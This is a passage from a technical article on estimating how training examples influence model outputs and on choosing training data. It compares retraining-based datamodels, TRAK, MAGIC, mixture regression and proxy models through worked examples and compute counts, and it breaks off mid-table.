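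Choosing training data also makes the problem less sparse. One test image may depend on only 250 training images, but the selected data has to work for a whole task. If 1,000 targets each have their own list of 250 images, the lists have 250,000 entries in total, five times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and could easily include every image in the pool. Fitting each target separately keeps each regression sparse, but brings back the problem that LASSO sets small weights to zero.

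### Why retraining is a poor way to filter data

Researchers can use the same retrained models to explain thousands of predictions, but when they filter data, they usually use them for a single decision about how to train the final model. Making that decision requires training on the pool many thousands of times first, and a great many of those models are then discarded.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, make a similar complaint about influence rankings in general, which they say are "consumed by the run they were computed for". They argue that researchers should instead use attribution to discover which properties make data useful, and turn these into rules that work on new data. They also want comparisons to count the compute used to discover a rule, and to give simpler methods the same extra compute. This is a position paper with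 no new experiments, so we don't yet know whether such rules would beat simpler filters.

The complaint is slightly too strong for datamodels, because the retrained models can be used for several selections from the same pool. Ilyas and colleagues published their subsets, margins and fitted datamodels, which cost about $53 in transfer fees to download. That is a low price for anyone choosing CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-9, but anyone working with a different collection of photographs has to retrain models on it and fit new datamodels.

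Adding even one photograph to the pool requires new training runs, because the old inclusion vectors have no entry for it and the old runs contain no information about its weight. Estimating that weight as precisely as the others takes about as many new runs as the original datamodel did, although one set of runs can cover all the additions at once. This is a serious drawback if the pool consists of web pages and grows every month. An alternative is to train a second model to predict an example's weight from its content. Covert and colleagues did something similar, training a neural network to predict how an example's effect changes with the size of the dataset. But the accuracy of the predicted weights would then depend on how well the second model generalises to new examples.

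A change to the model can also make the datamodel's weights less accurate, as in the earlier test with ResNet-18. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that training data influences small and large models in similar ways, so a larger model doesn't always require new runs. Other changes to the training procedure may matter more. Matlin and colleagues point out that a document's value depends on what the model has already learned. A text that helped early in training may be redundant later, and another may help only after the model has learned the basics.

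### Why more targets don't replace more runs

One might hope to need fewer runs for a selection because it averages the weights over many targets, which should cancel much of the noise. But all the targets share the same retrained models, so their errors are correlated. If the errors in an example's weight have a correlation of ρ between any two targets, averaging over n targets multiplies the variance of the error by

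ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With 1,000 targets and independent errors, the standard error would be 3% of its size for one target. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1, it would be 32%, about the same as with ten independent targets. Adding more targets would then hardly help, and only more runs could reduce the remaining error.

If only the average weights matter, one can record the mean loss over all the targets in each run and fit a single regression. With least squares, this gives the same weights as fitting each target separately and averaging, but with LASSO the two can differ because the penalty sets different weights to zero. Using a single regression avoids fitting thousands of them and saves a lot of storage, but it doesn't reduce the retraining. It also discards the separate weights, which could show whether the targets disagree.

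### The same count for a language model

Retraining takes far more computation for language models than for image classifiers. Training a language model takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the size of the larger model that *DsDm* used for comparison, would train on 26 billion tokens and take 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Training it 1,000 times, each time on half of the text, would take 10²³ FLOPs, as much as 500 full trainings. An A100 GPU running at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second, about 40% of its peak speed, would need roughly 220,000 hours. The eight-GPU machine that trained 300,000 image classifiers in just over a week would need more than three years.

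A thousand runs is also far too few. Splitting the 26 billion tokens into chunks of 1,024, as *DsDm* does, gives about 25 million chunks. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of a chunk's weight would be 2σ/√1,000, or 0.063σ, so the chunk would have to shift the output by about a fifth of a standard deviation to reach z = 3. At the rate from the experiment with 50 doctored images, 1,000 runs would be enough to find only two or three influential chunks. Ilyas and colleagues used six runs per CIFAR-10 image at α = 0.5. The same ratio for 25 million chunks would take about 150 million runs and 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs.

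Language-model researchers therefore mostly use retraining to check scores computed in other ways. Checking takes far fewer runs than fitting, and Park and colleagues find 100 to 500 models enough to estimate a linear datamodeling score. Even so, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces parts of language models back to their training data, limits its main retraining tests to models of at most 160 million parameters because of the cost. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for data attribution, includes tests on a seven-billion-parameter model, but they measure the effects of only 50 training sequences. For their selection experiments, *Small-to-Large Generalization* and *DsDm* instead compute the weights from the gradients of trained models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* scores 80 million training examples using three models of each size, and *DsDm* selects from a pool of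 about 217 million.

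## Replacing retraining with gradients from a few models

Researchers can use gradients to estimate a training example's influence from a few trained models instead of hundreds of thousands. A model's gradient on an image lists how much the output would change if each parameter increased slightly. If a training step on one photograph changes the parameters in a way that also raises the output on the target image, the photograph probably helped the model on that image. TRAK, a method Park and colleagues published in 2023, uses this idea to score every training example, and these scores can replace datamodel weights.

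### Turning a network into a logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts the log-odds of an answer as a weighted sum of its inputs. Statisticians have a short formula for how its output changes when one training example is removed, but there is none for a neural network. TRAK therefore replaces the trained network with a logistic regression that behaves almost the same way as long as the parameters stay close to their trained values.

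Let β be the list of the network's parameters, β* their values after training, and g(z) the gradient of the output on example z at β*. For β close to β*, the output is approximately

f(z; β) ≈ f(z; β*) + g(z)·(β − β*)

This is linear in the parameters, with the gradient g(z) serving as the input. The output f is the log-odds of the correct class, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. The usual training loss, −ln p, then equals ln(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of a logistic regression with two classes, right and wrong. A problem with many classes therefore becomes a single two-class regression. For language models, *DsDm* sums the log-odds of the correct next token over every position in a text.

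The approximation holds only near β*. A network retrained from a new seed usually ends up with very different parameters, so the linear version describes only small adjustments to one trained network. Averaging over several networks has to account for the differences between training runs.

### Shrinking the gradients

The formula for logistic regression requires inverting a square matrix with one row and one column for each parameter. For a language model with 125 million parameters, that matrix has 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries and takes up 62.5 petabytes at four bytes each. (*DsDm* gives the size as 500 terabytes, which is 125 times too small, though even that would be far too much to invert.)

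TRAK avoids this problem by multiplying every gradient by the same matrix of random numbers. This reduces each gradient to a much shorter list of k numbers, each a random mixture of all the original entries. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that this approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. The inner products matter because a small training step on example i changes the output on z by an amount proportional to g(i)·g(z). With k = 16,384, the value *DsDm* uses, the cosine of the angle between two gradients typically shifts by about 0.01, and the matrix to invert takes up about one gigabyte.

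With 125 million rows and 16,384 columns, the random matrix would take up about eight terabytes. Park and colleagues wrote software that generates its entries as needed without storing them, which made the projection more than 200 times faster than generating the matrix in blocks.

### The estimator

Fitting a logistic regression again without example i takes several iterations. Daryl Pregibon's formula from 1981 stops after one. It starts from the best parameters for the full data, drops i, and takes a single Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic curve fitted to the loss at that point. The output on the target z then falls by about

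φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the projected gradient of training example i, and pᵢ is the probability of a correct answer on it. R is a diagonal matrix with the entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and hᵢ measures how strongly example i determines its own prediction. Park and colleagues found that R and hᵢ had little effect on the quality of the estimates, so they dropped both. The scores of all n training examples are then

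φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

- φ(z) is the target's projected gradient, a column of k numbers. The superscript ᵀ turns columns into rows.
- Φ is a table with n rows and k columns that holds the projected gradients of the training examples.
- ΦᵀΦ is a k-by-k matrix that adds up the products of every pair of gradient entries over the training set. Multiplying by its inverse gives an example less credit for a direction that many other examples share.
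- Q is an n-by-n matrix with 1 − pᵢ in position i on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An example that the model already gets right with near certainty hardly pulls on the parameters, so its score is close to zero.

An invented case with two parameters shows the calculation. There are 14 training examples, and the log-odds on each equals one of the parameters or its negative. Six examples have the gradient (1, 0), two have (−1, 0), four have (0, 1) and two have (0, −1). The target's log-odds is the sum of the two parameters, so φ(z) is (1, 1). Training sets the first parameter to ln(6/2) and the second to ln(4/2).

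The matrix ΦᵀΦ has 8 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because eight examples depend on the first parameter and six on the second, so φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ is (1/8, 1/6). For an example with the gradient (1, 0), p is 6/8, so its score is 1/8 × 0.25, or 0.031. In this case we can also calculate the exact effect of retraining. Retraining without that example would make the first parameter ln(5/2) and lower the output on the target by 0.18.

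| Gradient | 1 − p | TRAK score | Pregibon's formula | Actual fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.75 | −0.094 | −0.57 | −0.69 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| (0, −1) | 0.67 | −0.111 | −0.60 | −0.69 |

The single step is fairly accurate. TRAK's scores rank the examples sensibly but are five to seven times too small, because they leave out R, whose entries here are about 0.2. In a network that fits its training data closely, the entries of R are near zero, and the scores can be wrong by a much larger factor. This error doesn't matter for ranking a pool or for the linear datamodeling score (LDS), but it makes a TRAK score an unreliable estimate of the size of an effect.

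### Averaging over a few models

Scores from a single trained model are noisy. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* describes a way to forecast the LDS of a large group of models from a small group. On CIFAR-10, two models were enough for this forecast with the other attribution methods, but TRAK needed five because its scores varied so much between models.

Park and colleagues train each model on a different random subset of the pool, usually half of it. Some subsets contain only one of two identical photographs, which makes that photograph's effect visible. TRAK then averages Q over the models, averages the rest of the formula separately, and multiplies the two averages.

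The last step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero, much as LASSO does to datamodel weights. This helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two tasks with two classes, perhaps because a prediction depends on fewer training examples when there are many classes.

The models don't have to be fully trained or independent. With 100 CIFAR-10 models, stopping after 10 of 25 passes through the data gave an LDS of 0.265, compared with 0.308 after all 25. With 100 snapshots from only five training runs, the LDS was 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs.

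TRAK also makes it much easier to add to the pool, because a new photograph needs only a gradient under the existing models, without any new training runs. Park and colleagues found that the scores improved slightly when each model also scored the examples it had not trained on.

### TRAK against datamodels

Park and colleagues compared the two methods in 2023, measuring all times on one A100 GPU. In the language task, BERT predicts whether a sentence answers a question.

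| | TRAK models | Hours | LDS | Datamodel runs | Hours | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 42 | 0.199 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 49 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 8,750 | 0.145 |
| BERT | 10 | 11 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 2,933 | 0.344 |

TRAK was 125 to 275 times faster and also more accurate. But the datamodels in this comparison were fitted to 5,000 runs, a sixtieth of what Ilyas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 at the same subsampling fraction, and Park and colleagues note that datamodels can overtake TRAK with more compute. The earlier rough estimate for datamodels fitted to 100,000 runs was a correlation of 0.7 with seed-averaged outputs. This test averages only five seeds, so seed noise would lower that to about 0.54. TRAK's best result on CIFAR-10 was 0.355, so it matches datamodels fitted to thousands of runs but probably not those fitted to hundreds of thousands.

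When Park and colleagues searched for training images whose removal would make models misclassify a CIFAR-10 test image, TRAK with 100 models did about as well as datamodels from 50,000 runs. But TRAK's scores agree poorly with individual datamodel weights. As mentioned earlier, their rank correlation was 0.26. With 20 models it was 0.19, and three other gradient methods scored 0.03 or less. Both results can hold because the search depends on the images ranked highest, while the rank correlation covers every image with a nonzero weight. Noise in the datamodel weights also lowers the correlation, but probably can't explain all of the disagreement. TRAK's success in the search is therefore weak evidence that its scores are good enough for choosing training data.

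In 2023, Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on short passages that state facts, then looked for the passages that had taught it each fact. Text search was much better than TRAK at finding passages that state the fact. But when they retrained without the passages TRAK had picked, accuracy on the facts fell by 34%, compared with 10% without the text search's picks and only 12% without the passages annotators had marked as stating the facts. The model may have learned some answers by combining passages, or from sentences with a similar form, and a search for matching text would miss both.

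### Differentiating through the training run

TRAK estimates how training would have gone without an example from trained models alone. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead works back through the training run itself. It gives every training example a multiplier on its loss, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is absent, and computes the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each multiplier. This derivative is the influence function, which earlier methods could only approximate for neural networks. Subtracting an example's derivative from the current output predicts the output without that example.

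Here is a training run with one parameter and two steps. The parameter starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards the label of one example. Example A has the label 4 and comes first, and example B has the label 1. The parameter goes from 0 to 2 and then to 1.5, which is the output. The calculation starts at the end:

1. The step on B moved the parameter by −0.5, so the derivative for B is −0.5.
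2. That step also halved any earlier difference in the parameter, because it moved the parameter halfway to a fixed point.
3. The step on A moved the parameter by 2, and half of that survived, so the derivative for A is 1.

The predicted output is 0.5 without A and 2 without B, and both predictions are correct. With both examples removed, the predicted output is 1, but the parameter would have stayed at 0. The order of the steps also matters. If B had come first, its derivative would have been +0.25, so it would have helped to raise the output instead of lowering it.

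A real run has thousands of steps and millions of parameters, but the procedure is the same. At each step, it computes how much the examples in that batch contributed, then passes the derivative back to the previous step. This requires the parameters from every step. Storing them all would take too much memory, so for a run of T steps, the algorithm keeps on the order of log T states at once and recomputes the others.

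The training run has to be fixed, with the same starting parameters and the same order of batches, so that only the missing examples differ. The predictions therefore apply to one particular model, which helps when explaining a deployed model's mistake. Decisions about the next model require repeating the calculation for several seeds and averaging the results.

Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the multipliers changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take some work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was enough to train for a few hundred steps and start the calculation from there, but this ignores the influence of the data in those steps.

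The predictions are very accurate when little data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the real losses with the predicted ones. They compared their results with those of two existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, the second of which estimates influence functions by approximating the curvature of the loss. On CIFAR-10, their LDS was 0.96, while the existing methods reached 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, to follow instructions, and measured its loss on exam questions. There the LDS was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing.

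This test is harder for TRAK than the one with random halves. Removing a random 1% changes the output very little, and part of that change is specific to the single training run, which a method built to predict averages can't capture. The mT5 experiment removed the highest-ranked passages and averaged over eight models, so TRAK could do well there and fail on Gemma-2B. Still, the 2025 results are a reason not to trust TRAK's scores for language models without checking them by retraining.

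For one target, the calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, which on CIFAR-10 was about 15 minutes on an A100. Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for a single target. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 minutes that Park and colleagues reported for TRAK with 20 models, so the two groups must have used very different code or numbers of models. TRAK needs little extra compute for more targets, while this calculation needs another pass back through the training run for each one. Covering all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would take as much compute as training the model 180,000 to 300,000 times. The retraining runs for the datamodels at α = 0.5 covered the same images with the compute of 150,000 trainings.

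### Many targets at once

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduced the number of passes needed for a large set of targets in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (September 2026). Their method relies on the fact that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. A backward pass that starts from the sum of two targets' outputs therefore returns the sum of their influence scores, and the same holds for any weighted sum.

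Suppose three training examples have influences of 1, 0 and 2 on one target and 0, 1 and 2 on another. A single pass for the sum returns 1, 1 and 4. To estimate each target's scores separately, the method rescales this list to fit that target as closely as possible. This takes one more pass, forward through the training run, to measure how strongly each target's influences overlap with the list. Here both targets get 0.5, 0.5 and 2. These estimates are correct for the third example, which influences both targets equally, but wrong for the first two, which influence the targets differently. More passes with different mixtures of the targets recover more of these differences.

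Chen and colleagues tried this with 500 targets, using ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories. Their method, SPELL, chooses mixtures that give every target equal importance. The table shows SPELL's LDS after removing a random 1% or 5% of the training data. With 500 passes, each target has its own pass, as in the method of Ilyas and Engstrom.

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
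|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A fifth of the passes gives about half the accuracy. Choosing the mixtures better would not help much. Even 50 mixtures chosen with full knowledge of the influences reached only 0.39 on CIFAR-10, because 500 images depend on the training data in more than 50 different ways. Accuracy also falls if the number of targets grows without more passes. Chen and colleagues did not compare SPELL with TRAK, so it isn't clear which is better for the same compute.

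A second method, MAGE, is designed to recover the influence scores themselves. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error over all the scores was 16%, compared with 78% for SPELL. But its LDS was 0.34, slightly worse than for random mixtures. A few targets with large influences account for most of the total error, whereas the LDS weights every target equally. Someone looking for the training examples with the largest effects on a set of targets might prefer MAGE.

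### Choosing data with a single pass

Choosing training data by average weight requires only each example's average influence over the targets. In the small example above, these averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, half of what the single pass returned. So one backward pass from the average loss over a task gives the exact average derivative for every example in the pool. This takes as much compute as three to five trainings for each seed, regardless of the number of targets.

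But these derivatives describe small changes to the full pool, and a selection may discard half of it. On CIFAR-10, their predictions already become noticeably less accurate as the share of data removed rises from 1% to 5%, and Ilyas and Engstrom report a further decline at 20%. The fine-tuned story model showed no such drop, so the derivatives may stay accurate over a much wider range of removals for fine-tuning than for training from scratch.

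Redundancy is a more basic problem. A derivative at the full pool is similar to a datamodel weight with a subsampling fraction close to 1, so using such derivatives to select training data could discard every copy in a group of duplicates.

Selecting in stages could keep each step within the range where the predictions are accurate. Removing 3.4% of the remaining examples 20 times halves the pool. With a new backward pass at each stage, this would take at most the compute of 60 to 100 full trainings per seed. It would also protect the last remaining duplicate, because its derivative would rise once the others were gone. Neither Ilyas and Engstrom nor Chen and colleagues tested this.

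### Noise or approximation error

More compute helps retraining much more than it helps TRAK. The noise in a datamodel's weights keeps shrinking as the number of runs grows, but averaging more models doesn't remove the error from TRAK's approximations. With 100 snapshots in each case, going from 10 independent training runs to 100 raised TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 only from 0.350 to 0.355. Retraining therefore becomes more accurate than TRAK at some point, probably between 5,000 and 100,000 runs on CIFAR-10. Few people choosing data for a large model could train it anywhere near that many times.

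Storage can also limit TRAK. At four bytes per number, the table Φ for CIFAR-10 takes up four gigabytes per model with gradients shortened to 20,000 numbers. For the 217 million text chunks in *DsDm*, with gradients shortened to 16,384 numbers, it would take up 14 terabytes per model.

Both gradient methods need a model and an output with useful derivatives. Retraining needs only a recorded result, so it also works for decision trees and for a robot that either completes a task or fails.

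## Retraining on groups of data or with smaller models

Retraining becomes practical when there are fewer weights to estimate or when each run takes less compute. Researchers reduce the number of weights by including or leaving out whole groups of examples, such as all the images of one class or all the text from one source. They reduce the compute per run by training a proxy model, a smaller version of the model they care about.

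### Fewer, larger units

Measuring a typical weight for one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images to three standard errors takes about two million runs, according to the sample-size formula. We could instead split the images into 100 random groups of 500 and include or leave out each group as a whole. If the images' effects add up and vary randomly around zero, a group's effect is typically √500, or about 22, times as large as a single image's, while the noise stays the same. The number of runs needed then falls by a factor of 500, to about 4,000.

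These weights would be nearly useless for selecting data, though, because the effects of good and bad images mostly cancel out within a random group, so the groups are much alike. If the effects are normally distributed, keeping the best 50 groups gives only 4.5% of the gain from keeping the best 25,000 images.

Grouping works much better when the members of a group have similar effects. If all 500 images in each group had the same effect, the difference of means would need only about 900 runs. Least squares would need little more than 101 runs, the minimum needed to determine the weights and the constant.

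Most real groups contain both examples that help the target and examples that hurt it. Suppose 300 photographs in a class each raise the target's margin by 0.01 and the other 200 each lower it by 0.01. The class gets a weight of 1, so the rule keeps all of it, although keeping only the helpful photographs would have raised the margin by 3. With 250 of each kind, the class would appear to have no effect. Group weights also don't capture redundancy between groups, unless the datamodel includes interactions, as those of Heidari and colleagues do.

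### Choosing ImageNet classes

Transfer learning means training a network on a large dataset and then adapting it to a smaller target task. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, asked which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes help or harm the adapted network. They trained 7,540 networks, each on a random 500 classes, which took about half an hour per network on one GPU, or about 3,770 GPU-hours in total. For each target task, they froze all but the last layer of every network, trained a new last layer on the task, and recorded the probability of the correct answer on each target image. A class's score is its difference of means, which is the average probability for networks trained with the class minus the average for those trained without it. The frozen layers were never trained on the excluded classes, which avoids the problem with Feldman and Zhang's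 shortcut.

Jain and colleagues then removed the classes with the most negative scores and trained again. For comparison, they also trained on only the classes related to the target task according to WordNet, a database of word meanings. The table shows the accuracy on five of the 11 tasks:

| Target task | All of ImageNet | Without the harmful classes | Related classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
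| CIFAR-100 | 59.4% | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Car models | 39.6% | 40.6% | 21.7% |
| Flowers | 82.9% | 82.9% | – |

Accuracy rose on 10 of the 11 tasks, with a median gain of 0.8 percentage points. These gains are probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues tried removing different numbers of classes and reported the best result for each task. Choosing related classes worked well for cats and dogs, but on the other seven tasks where they tried it, the networks did worse than with all of ImageNet. The scores are also specific to the task, and those computed for CIFAR-10 gave smaller gains on other tasks.

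The class scores were much less reliable for single images than for whole tasks. In 26 cases where a class seemed to be particularly harmful to predictions on one CIFAR-10 image, removing the class made the networks classify that image correctly more often in 16 cases and less often in nine.

Jain and colleagues also trained 71,828 networks to fit datamodels to individual ImageNet images. That is nearly ten times as many networks as they trained for classes, but ImageNet has about 1,200 times as many images as classes. Some of the images with the most extreme weights still had real problems, such as being mislabelled or also appearing in the CIFAR-10 test set. But the researchers trained only one network for every 17 images, so the order of the rest is probably mostly noise.

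### Regression on data mixtures

Developers of language models have to decide how much training text to take from each source, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, made this choice by training small models on random mixtures and fitting a regression that predicts a model's loss from the share of each source.

The inputs are proportions rather than zeros and ones. With three sources, an inclusion vector might be (1, 0, 1), while a mixture might be (0.6, 0, 0.4). Every run uses the same number of tokens, so a larger share for one source means less of the others. As with subsets of a fixed size, a linear coefficient therefore measures only how useful a source is relative to the others. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) connects the method to an older branch of statistics, the design of experiments on blends, in which the ingredients'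 shares must also add up to one.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used 17 sources from the Pile, a public text collection. They trained 512 models, each with one million parameters, on a billion tokens each. They fitted the regression to the models' loss on web text because it was the best indicator of performance on most other tasks. They then predicted the loss for a large number of simulated mixtures, averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens from the averaged mixture. They estimated that the small models together took about 2% as much compute as the large one.

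The researchers tested the predictions by training 64 models, each with a billion parameters, on new data mixtures. The rank correlation between predicted and real losses was 0.88 for linear regression and 0.97 for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. A linear function can't represent diminishing returns, such as code helping more when its share rises from 0% to 5% than from 50% to 55%.

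The improvement on benchmark tasks was less impressive. The chosen mixture gave an average score of 47.3, compared with 45.1 for the mixture that the Pile's creators picked by hand. But training only on web text gave 46.8, achieving about three-quarters of the gain without any small models.

In *Olmix* (2026), Chen, Murray and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested the choices these methods involve while preparing the data for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They found that the number of runs need only grow in proportion to the number of sources, m. They recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs with a log-linear regression, which predicts the loss as a constant plus the exponential of a weighted sum of the shares. For 24 sources, the minimum is 75 runs, whereas LightGBM needed more than 118 to fit well. By the same rule, Liu and colleagues would have needed at least 54 runs for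 their 17 sources, rather than the 512 they used.

They also found that one should not simply take the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Models trained on that mixture did worse than models trained on one kept closer to the sources' natural proportions. The search favours overestimates here too, as it did with top-ranked examples. A mixture can also require more text from a source than exists, so Chen and colleagues capped repetition at four passes through any source. Fitting a separate regression for each task gave better mixtures than one regression on the average. (With linear least squares the two would have been equivalent, but the exponential breaks this.)

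Their method also reduces the compute needed when the pool of sources changes. When developers add or revise a source, they can keep the relative shares of the unaffected sources and re-estimate only the rest. Over five successive changes, ending with 64 sources, this took 74% fewer proxy runs than starting over each time and kept 95% of the improvement over natural proportions.

Two other methods get more information from each training run. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the losses recorded throughout each small run to choose mixtures that change during training. It beat the original method with 128 small models instead of 512. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes training one model per component of the data and merging their parameters to imitate training on a mixture. The merged models behaved much like models trained on the real mixtures when training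 had changed the parameters only slightly, and somewhat less so after larger changes.

### When a small model can replace a large one

All of this is useful only if small models rank data the way large ones do. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, calls this the core assumption of Liu and colleagues' method. It also describes formulas in which the best mixture changes with the scale of training.

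In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry tested the assumption on language models with 37 million to 760 million parameters. They trained a model of each size on each of ten training sets. Six sets came from single sources such as books or Wikipedia. Selection methods produced the other four, including one made of the examples that *DsDm* ranked worst. For each of six test sets, they compared the losses of the small and large models across the ten training sets.

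The losses of the proxy and large models were highly correlated, even when the proxy was trained with 175 times less compute than the largest model. (The appendix describes a larger proxy for this comparison, which would make it 85 times less.) With 370 times less compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but fell on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. A proxy can be informative even if it is bad at the task. On two multiple-choice tests, small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the large model.

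But ten training sets as different as books and code documentation are fairly easy to rank. Random halves of one pool differ far less, and a datamodel has to detect those smaller differences. The image experiments in *Small-to-Large Generalization* are closer to that task. Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores from networks of different widths and used them to predict the outputs of the widest network on random subsets. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the TRAK scores came from networks 1,000 times smaller. But TRAK's errors and the seed noise keep the linear datamodeling score low at every width, and may hide some of the disagreement between small and large networks.

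They also used proxies to select text for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected text beat random text with every proxy, and the gain shrank only once the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. Training the smallest proxy, with 125 million parameters, took 1/34 of the compute needed for the largest, but the total compute for scoring fell only by a factor of six. Almost all of the scoring compute goes to computing and shortening gradients for 80 million pieces of text, whatever the size of the model. Retraining has no such step, so using a smaller model reduces its total compute by nearly the same factor as the compute for training one model.

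The proxy's training settings can matter as much as its size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web-text collection, one with more duplicates removed. The version with more duplicates gave better models at one learning rate (the size of each training step) but worse ones at a slightly higher rate.

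A single training step shows how this can happen. A step of size η changes the loss on the task by about −aη + bη², where a measures how well the step's direction lowers that loss and b measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose a is 3 and b is 20 for one dataset, while a is 2 and b is 5 for another. With η = 0.01, the first dataset lowers the loss more, by 0.028 compared with 0.020, but with η = 0.1 the second lowers it more, by 0.15 compared with 0.10.

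Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a very low learning rate, at which the first term dominates. They compared 23 ways of preparing training data on the 125-million-parameter proxy and on a billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. When the proxy's learning rate was at least 30 times lower than usual, the rank correlation between the two models' results was above 0.95.

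*DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 text collections using models of 14 sizes, from four million to a billion parameters. Predicting the best collection with small models took much less compute for two sets of exam questions than for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. For questions about social situations, prediction was difficult at every size.

### Replacing robot trials with a loss

The outcome that matters for a robot is how often it completes a task, and measuring this takes physical trials. Testing 10,000 retrained models ten times each would take 100,000 trials. *DataMIL* replaces the trials with a loss. A person demonstrates the task a few times, and the loss measures how far each model's actions are from the demonstrator's in the same situations.

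A low loss doesn't guarantee success, since a small error at the wrong moment can make the robot drop an object. In simulation, where trials are easy to run, the researchers fitted one datamodel to success rates and another to the loss. They then trained on the top tenth of the data as ranked by each datamodel. On four tasks, the data chosen by loss gave only slightly lower success rates.

They used full retraining only for small models in a simulator with 50 tasks. They trained 10,000 models on random subsets, each containing about a tenth of the data, and reused these models for every task. The training took 60 to 70 GPU-hours. Training on the selected data gave a success rate about 10% higher than the best alternative, which chose demonstrations by their similarity to the target task. For a larger robot model, they replaced retraining with gradients, differentiating through the last 100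 steps of training.

The best group size depended on the amount of data. With 4,500 demonstrations, scoring pieces of 15 time steps worked better than scoring longer pieces or whole demonstrations. With about 300,000 demonstrations, the model trained on each piece too rarely for reliable scores, so the researchers scored whole demonstrations.

With the larger model, the average success rate on ten simulated tasks was 37.8%, against 36.4% for the best similarity method, and *DataMIL* came first on only two of them. The results on real robots were much better:

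| Real-robot task | *DataMIL* | Best other method | Trials per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 50.0% | 57.1% | 14 |
| Pouch | 70.6% | 41.2% | 17 |
| Sink | 64.1% | 46.2% | 39 |
| Three tasks with one selection | 59.4% | 50.0% | 32 |

The sink task used a type of robot that did not appear in the pool. The simulated pool came from one kind of robot and camera view, so similar-looking demonstrations were usually relevant, whereas the real pool combined data from many laboratories. However, there were few trials. On the pouch task, the difference is 12 successes against seven, and each method had only one trained model.

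### Planning a fixed budget

The first step is to choose how to group the data, because this largely determines the number of training runs. Each group should be as large as possible while its members still probably affect the task in the same way. If a group turns out to matter a lot, one can split it by topic or quality and do more runs on the parts. The proxy model should be the smallest one that gives the same ranking of a few very different training sets as a larger model.

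Suppose someone plans to train a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and will spend up to a tenth of that on choosing the mixture. Chen and colleagues trained their proxies on about 100 tokens per parameter, so doubling the size of the proxy makes each run four times as expensive. With at least 3(m + 1) runs for m sources, the options are:

| Proxy parameters | FLOPs per run | Affordable runs | Most sources |
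|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 1.35 × 10¹⁷ | 444 | 147 |
| 30 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ | 111 | 36 |
| 60 million | 2.16 × 10¹⁸ | 27 | 8 |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, proxy models with at least 15 million parameters had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with billion-parameter models, compared with 0.73 for proxies with one million parameters. None of these options would make it possible to estimate weights for individual pieces of text, as the earlier count for a language model showed.

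With 24 sources and 30-million-parameter proxies, the budget could look like this:

| Purpose | Runs | FLOPs | Share of the final training |
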